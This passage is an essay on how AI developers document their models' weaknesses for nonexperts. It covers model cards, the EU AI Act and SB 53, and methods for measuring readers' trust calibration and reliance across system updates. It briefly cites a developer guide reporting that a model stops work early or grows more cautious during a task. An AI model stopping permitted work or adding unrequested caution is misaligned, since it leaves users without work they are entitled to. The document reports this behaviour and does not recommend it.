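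Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, gives the plainest account of the model's everyday weaknesses. It explains what to do if the model stops before the work is done, repeats existing code instead of merging it, or becomes more cautious during a task. The guide is organised by what the user notices, which is what a nonexpert needs, but an office worker has no reason to open it.

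OpenAI's launch post from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9% on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. The opening gives no human baseline or uncertainty range for any of them, although even a perfect score needs a range if the test was small. These are also the least useful scores for a capability profile, because a test that a model has nearly maxed out reveals very little about where the model is weak.

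The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a much better statement of limits. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone can understand this statement, and every card could use it. However, it concerns alignment and doesn't tell readers which tasks the model does badly.

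OpenAI also publishes a short safety overview, which is the right idea for readers who won't open the card. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra there as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. An official would still need to know how often the new model responds unsafely, since a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. OpenAI also uses the term "Pareto improvement" in the overview, and few nonexperts will know it means that the model got better at one thing without getting worse at another.

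Google's model cards are short and have a section headed "Known Limitations", so a nonexpert can easily find the limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and the model's knowledge cutoff date, then refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The section in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* is nearly identical. It includes a sentence about recent work to strengthen the model's safeguards, which is not a limitation. It also gives two knowledge cutoffs, March 2026 for some domains and January 2025 for others, without naming the domains. An office that asks the model about a recent change in the law can't tell which date applies.

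Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, so it isn't fair to compare it with the other two companies' flagships. But the limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also only refers readers to another card, the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro its most advanced model for complex tasks when it released it in February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends the model for "multi-week enterprise processes", but its limitations section has little that would help a company decide which parts of such a process to check.

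| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weaknesses do they name? | Stopping early, repeating code, growing too cautious | Limits of the alignment tests | Hallucinations, slowness, out-of-date knowledge |
| Where? | Guide for programmers | Alignment section of the system card | "Known Limitations" section of the model card |
| Does the text give ranges and baselines? | The launch post's opening compares the model with its predecessor, without ranges | The launch post's opening gives neither; the safety overview compares the model with a predecessor | The limitations section gives neither |
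| Could a nonexpert find the weaknesses? | Probably not | Only by reading the card | Yes, but they are too vague to act on |

Google's section is the easiest to find but the least informative. Anthropic's guide is the most useful, though it is the hardest for a nonexpert to find. A writer who needs a developer's account of weak areas should search the product documentation as well as the card. For example, Google Cloud explains that its Gemini products may be overconfident or misread the context in unusual situations that their training data didn't cover well. This description is still general, but it gives a reader more to look for than the word "hallucinations" does.

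### Why strengths come first

Launch posts exist to win customers, and a company that lists its weaknesses looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Developers also choose which tests to report, and Reuel and colleagues note that they choose inconsistently. Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every statement is true. If the maker of the office's assistant reported only its 95% on letters, readers could easily expect the same of contracts and scheduling.

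Voluntary promises have not fully removed this incentive. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Google committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which a spokesperson called "forthcoming". Google then published a card that an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. According to Fortune, Google planned to release a fuller safety report only once for each family of models. The expert objected that versions adapted for particular purposes can behave quite differently from the original. Around the same time, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

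There is slight evidence that good documentation attracts users. *What's documented in AI?* also describes an experiment in which the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads rose moderately afterwards. The experiment tested more detailed cards in general, and cards that led with weaknesses might have had a different effect.

Developers have good reasons to publish long technical documents. Other researchers can't repeat a test without its settings, and safety specialists need the details to judge whether a dangerous ability is close to a threshold. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that these documents have become part of how developers answer to the public for their models, even though the evidence that matters most to release decisions often isn't public. Cutting the documents to two pages would leave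 even less of that evidence public.

Brevity is also harder for a general-purpose model than for a smile detector. A developer can't know that one customer cares about meetings with Tokyo and another about employment contracts. A precise account of some weaknesses, such as ways around a safeguard, would help attackers. New versions also come out quickly, so referring readers to an earlier card saves a lot of repetition. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026.

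These arguments justify the long card but not the lack of a short one. A developer that has tested a model on dozens of tasks could list the five or ten worst results for ordinary work on one page, with the number of tasks tested and a human baseline, and link each result to the technical detail. Evaluation Cards provides two views of each record, which shows that the short and long cards can use the same set of facts.

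### What the law requires

The strongest legal duty to describe weak areas is in the European Union's AI Act, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that the organisations using the system can understand. The instructions must give the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. For a benefits agency, that could mean separate results for speakers of less common languages.

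These duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Even then, the duties would probably not apply to the office's assistant, because translating letters and arranging meetings are not normally high-risk uses.

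The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build products on its model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". It must also prepare technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it. It doesn't have to publish either. The Act does require a public summary of the content used for training, so a member of the public has a right to learn roughly what went into a model but not what it does badly. (Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.)

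California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines mainly by the amount of computing power used in training. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require accuracy figures for ordinary tasks, so a developer could comply without disclosing that its model gets meeting times wrong.

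None of these laws requires a developer to test its document on readers. The AI Act comes closest. Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions that users can understand, and must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But a provider can claim to have met that standard without showing the instructions to any user. EU law is stricter about medicines, whose package leaflets must reflect consultations with the kinds of patients who will read them.

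## Testing the document on readers and keeping it current

Readers can come away from a document with the wrong expectations even if the writer has checked every figure. To test for this, the writer has to ask readers what they expect of the system in each area, see which of its results they use, and compare both with the measured rates. An update to the system can make even a successful document misleading, so the writer has to keep checking it after publication.

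### Measuring what readers expect

Let *e* be the success rate a reader expects in an area and *p* the measured rate. Then

signed error = *e* − *p*

absolute error = |*e* − *p*|

A positive signed error means overtrust, and a negative one means undertrust. When signed errors are averaged over several areas, overtrust in one cancels undertrust in another, which doesn't happen with absolute errors.

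Discrimination is how well a reader separates strong areas from weak ones. A simple measure is

discrimination = (*e* in strongest area − *e* in weakest area) / (*p* in strongest area − *p* in weakest area)

The score is 1 if the reader expects the full difference in performance between areas, 0 if she expects the same performance in every area, and negative if she expects the AI to do better in the areas where it does worse.

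The table shows invented results for three groups of readers in the office, where the assistant succeeds at 95% of letters, 70% of contracts and 40% of scheduling tasks:

| What they read | Expected success: letters, contracts, scheduling | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80, 80, 80 | +11.7 | 21.7 | 0 |
| A generic warning | 68, 68, 68 | −0.3 | 19.0 | 0 |
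| An area-by-area table | 90, 72, 50 | +2.3 | 5.7 | 0.73 |

Suppose staff use the assistant for a kind of task only when they expect at least 60% success. Readers of the generic warning would then use it for everything, as would people who read nothing. Only the third group would stop using it for scheduling and keep using it for letters and contracts, which is the right policy given the actual success rates. Their estimates are off by as much as 10 points, but each falls on the correct side of 60%. Someone who looked only at the mean signed error would still pick the generic warning as the best version.

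Under the manager's stricter 80% rule for unchecked use, the generic warning would at least lead people to check everything, but only the third group would get all three areas right.

The tester should calculate each reader's error before averaging. If the system scores 70% on contracts, and half the readers expect 40% while the other half expect 100%, the group's average is exactly right but every reader is wrong by 30 points.

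Steyvers and colleagues used a finer measure, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.6, and the models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. If the third group in the office applied their three estimates to 100 tasks of each kind, they would score 0.78, counting ties as half. A document that gives only one rate per area can't raise their score above that, because it gives every letter the same rate.

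### Measuring what readers do

Appropriate reliance means accepting good output and rejecting bad output. It takes two numbers:

acceptance of good output = good results used / all good results

rejection of bad output = bad results rejected / all bad results

In 100 tasks of each kind, the assistant produces 205 good results and 95 bad ones. People who use it for everything accept all the good results and reject none of the bad. The third group accepts 165 of the 205 (80%) and rejects 60 of the 95 (63%).

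People with more accurate expectations of a model don't always make better decisions. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could suspect a mistake but not correct it. A tester should therefore measure readers' decisions as well as their expectations.

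### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire is much easier to run than either measurement. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a common one, which asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". None of the statements refers to a particular kind of task, so a reader who expects 68% success on every kind could give the same answers as one who expects 95%, 70% and 40% on three different kinds.

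Trust scores do contain some information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on both a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and that the short form predicts whether people intend to rely on the system. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they would rely on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (*r* = 0.425). Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) even relied on AI more than on human experts while trusting it less, partly because they found AI easier to approach.

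A fall in the score also doesn't show whether readers have become better calibrated or just more pessimistic. Alongside the other measures, a questionnaire is useful for finding out whether people are willing to use the system at all.

### Disputes about appropriate reliance

Researchers agree that people should accept good advice and reject bad advice, but not on how to count it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice:

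| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The appropriateness view leaves out the last two cases because someone who already agreed with the AI has not shown that she relied on it. Its two rates are

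correct AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

correct self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

(The remaining two experiments used a third definition, under which the first row of the table counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing studies has to check what the words mean in each.)

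Measuring these rates requires people to answer before they see the advice, which office staff rarely do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an alternative that uses a control group without AI. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI's answer to a question, but only 10% of the people who saw that answer do, then roughly 75% of those who would have disagreed accepted it (30 of every 40). This design is usually more realistic for a document about an office assistant.

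Some researchers combine the two rates into one score, which can hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at adopting right advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often than before (37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%). If a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its output will raise a combined score, so testers should report both rates.

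A deeper objection is that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. A tester should judge her decision by what she knew when she made it. They also argue that researchers can't call a choice biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how they would be scored. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard.

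The objection applies to the office. The third group rejected 40 good meeting times and accepted 35 faulty letters and summaries, but each choice was sensible given the rates they had read. Their scores of 80% and 63% are the highest anyone could get by applying the 60% rule to whole areas.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with the best achievable score. They split the shortfall into two parts:

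reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

*B* is the person's score, and *R* is the best possible score with the information available. *R*₀ is the higher of the scores from always using the AI and never using it. *R*ₘ is the best score for someone who uses the AI as often as this person does.

To apply this to the office, suppose that a usable result saves 4 minutes and a faulty one wastes 6, which would give a 60% threshold. Over 100 tasks of each kind, the assistant saves 350 minutes on letters and 100 on contracts, but loses 200 on scheduling. The best policy is to use it only for letters and contracts, which saves 450 minutes (*R*). Using it for everything saves 250 (*R*₀). A clerk who uses it for letters and scheduling but not contracts saves only 150. Her reliance loss is zero because she uses it for two thirds of her tasks, as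 often as she should. Her discrimination loss is (450 − 150) / 200, or 1.5. Telling her to trust the assistant more, or to trust it less, would not help. People who use it for everything have the opposite problem, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

The distinction changed how a well-known experiment with law school entrance questions was interpreted. The researchers who ran it had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did over-rely, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept hurt it far more.

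Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path is shorter, gets the right answer, and is injured in a storm because the shorter path has no shelter. Her trust was well calibrated, but she had asked the wrong question. Measures of calibration need a known right answer, a fixed goal and a stable standard, and many decisions lack all three. The objection matters little for meeting times, but much more for work like the literature course that Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to design, where he couldn't always tell a weakness of the system from a difference of taste. For such work, a tester can measure whether readers predict other people's verdicts, such as how many of ten teachers would use the course, but should not call that accuracy.

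### Running the test

No standard test exists for capability profiles. The procedure below combines features of the experiments on AI users.

1. Recruit people who will actually use the document. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their own jobs.
2. Randomly assign each reader to one version, such as the existing staff guide, a generic warning or the new table. If readers choose their own version, the careful ones may all pick the longest.
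3. Explain what a usable result is worth and what a mistake costs. Otherwise a clerk who checks every letter may simply be imagining a worse mistake than the tester had in mind.
4. Describe tasks that don't appear in the document and ask how likely the assistant is to get each one right. Include an area the document leaves out, to see whether readers assume it is fine. Everyone should get the same mix of tasks, because in the experiment by Ventura and colleagues the cases people saw mattered far more to measured calibration than what they had read.
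5. Show real results, some good and some bad, and ask whether the reader would use each one, check it or do the work another way. Give no feedback until the end, or readers will learn from the test instead of the document.
6. Compare the versions separately for readers with low and high numeracy, and for those with little and much experience of AI.
7. Repeat the test a month later with new tasks and without the document.

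Payment for accuracy in the fourth step should reward honest estimates. One rule that does this pays

1 − (*q* − outcome)²

euros per prediction, where *q* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reader who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 79 cents by saying so and 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A rule that simply paid for guessing "right" or "wrong" correctly would not reveal whether she believed 55% or 95%.

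The delayed retest matters because a document has to work weeks after people read it, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. The tester should also count how many readers changed their estimates at all. An average change of 5 points could mean that every reader moved by 5, or that a quarter moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly separates inertia from learning in the 7,200 trials that Biswas and colleagues collected.

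### How many readers

The number of readers needed depends on how much they differ from one another and how small an improvement is worth detecting. For a comparison of two versions,

readers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of readers' mean absolute errors and *d* is the smallest difference that matters. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

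Suppose a pilot test finds a standard deviation of 12 points, and the office wants to detect an improvement of 5 points. The formula gives 15.7 × (12/5)², or 91 readers per version and 273 for three versions. If a quarter of the readers are likely to miss the retest, the office should start with 122 per version.

Each reader counts as one observation, no matter how many predictions she makes, because her predictions all reflect the same opinions. Biswas and colleagues accounted for this by grouping their data by participant.

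Testing readers' decisions takes a similar number of people. The office would need 95 readers per version to detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who would use the assistant for scheduling. Testing whether a version helps less numerate readers 5 points more than numerate ones takes about four times as many people as the basic comparison, or roughly 360 per version. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants in total, so most were too small to test for that kind of difference reliably.

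An office with 30 staff can't run such a test, but it can show a draft to eight or ten people, ask for their estimates in each area, and ask which results they would check. If most of them would send out a meeting time without checking it, the office can tell without a formula that the draft has failed. Companies that publish a document for millions of users can and should run the full test.

### Updates that raise accuracy and lower performance

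A document that passes the test still describes only one version of the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows how an update can hurt people who knew the old version well. In its hypothetical example, a doctor has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall, at 98% instead of 95%, but whose errors are on elderly patients.

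In a test of the idea, online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. So accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin was right 80% of the time overall, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as mistakes on blue squares.

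Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the updated Marvin made only some of its old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares, players did better than those with no update. When it made mistakes on different objects, players did worse than those who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

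compatibility = tasks that both versions get right / tasks that the old version gets right

Suppose the office repeats its 40 contract tests after an update. The old version got 28 summaries right. The new one gets 34 right, including 25 of the original 28, so its compatibility is 25/28, or 89%. The update corrected nine summaries but introduced errors in three that had been right.

The game was artificial, and its AI was far simpler than a chatbot. But later work has found the same kind of breakage in language models. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reports that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over successive updates to commercial models. Even when an update improved overall accuracy, it turned at least one right answer wrong 88% of the time.

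In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but they also broke some answers that had been correct. One old model correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor answered the howler monkey. On a short programming test, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 answers that the old model had got right. No warning sign the researchers tested, such as low confidence, predicted which answers would break on every kind of task. Updates to larger models may break fewer answers, but an office can't assume so without testing.

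Developers can reduce the problem by training a new version to keep succeeding where the old one did, as *MUSCLE* (2024) and Bansal and colleagues propose. Users can only find out what has changed and adjust, and they tend to do so late. According to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Even just telling users that the model has changed can help repair trust after failures.

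### How an accurate document goes out of date

Suppose an update changes the office assistant's success rates to 75% for letters, 85% for contracts and 86% for scheduling (these figures are also invented). The average across the three areas rises from 68% to 82%. Staff who still expect 90%, 72% and 50% now have a mean signed error of −11.3 percentage points and a mean absolute error of 21.3. Their estimates are about as far off as those of people who hadn't read the document were before the update, but are now too low on average instead of too high.

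Under the manager's 80% rule, all three old instructions are now wrong. Staff waste time checking summaries and meeting times, and send letters unchecked even though a quarter contain a mistake. In a month with 200 letters, that means 50 faulty ones instead of 10. Because most of the office's work is letters, its overall share of correct results falls from 86% to 78%, although the average across areas has gone up.

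Outdated warnings can do harm for years because limitations sound permanent. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that people who play down AI tend to describe current systems and overlook steady improvement. Its example is a 2018 claim, based on a flawed experiment, that machine translation had equalled human translators. By 2025, the claim looked much more reasonable.

After an update, overtrust is probably more urgent to correct than undertrust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which workers who underestimate an improving AI still benefit from it, but more slowly. Workers who overestimate it may cut their own effort so far that a better AI leaves them with worse results. This is a reason to announce new weaknesses before new strengths, although the model does not show how often such losses occur.

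### Dating, marking and withdrawing

A document should give its publication date, the date of the tests and the exact version of the system tested. The version can be hard to establish. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine used dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. A company can also change a product's instructions or search tools while leaving the model the same.

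An office should ask its supplier for a version that won't change, if one is available, and rerun a small set of its own tests every month to catch unannounced changes. It should use the same tasks each time so that it can see which ones have started to fail as well as how the total score has changed.

When a rate changes, the writer should correct the figure at once but be slower to relax the instruction. The rise from 28 good summaries out of 40 to 34 may be due to chance, which would produce a split at least as uneven as nine fixed and three broken about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 71% to 93%, so the true rate could still be below the manager's 80% threshold. If the measured rate stayed at 85%, she would need about 250 tests before the whole interval was above that threshold. Staff already check all 50 summaries a month, so they can collect that evidence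 in five months by recording the results. Warning readers about a new weakness requires less evidence, because a few unnecessary checks do little harm.

The writer should put the changed areas at the top and say when an old warning no longer applies. Just deleting the warning is not enough, because people revise their beliefs slowly and many will remember the old advice. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, suggests "update cards" that list what has changed, or a model card with the changes highlighted. He warns that frequent cards would be impractical to maintain and could overload readers. An office can avoid most of that burden by issuing a notice only when an instruction changes or a rate moves enough to matter.

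After the invented update, with 43 of 50 meeting times correct, the notice could read:

> The supplier updated the assistant on 1 December 2026, and we have repeated our tests. About 25 of every 100 letters now contain a mistake, up from 5, so send letters to the translation agency. About 14 of every 100 meeting times across time zones are wrong, down from 60. Our old warning no longer applies, and you can use the assistant for these meetings again, but keep looking up each person's local time while we run more tests. Contract summaries may have improved, but keep checking every one.

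The notice should also have an expiry date. Staff no longer need the comparison with the old version once they have adjusted, and it doesn't help new employees who never saw the earlier warning.
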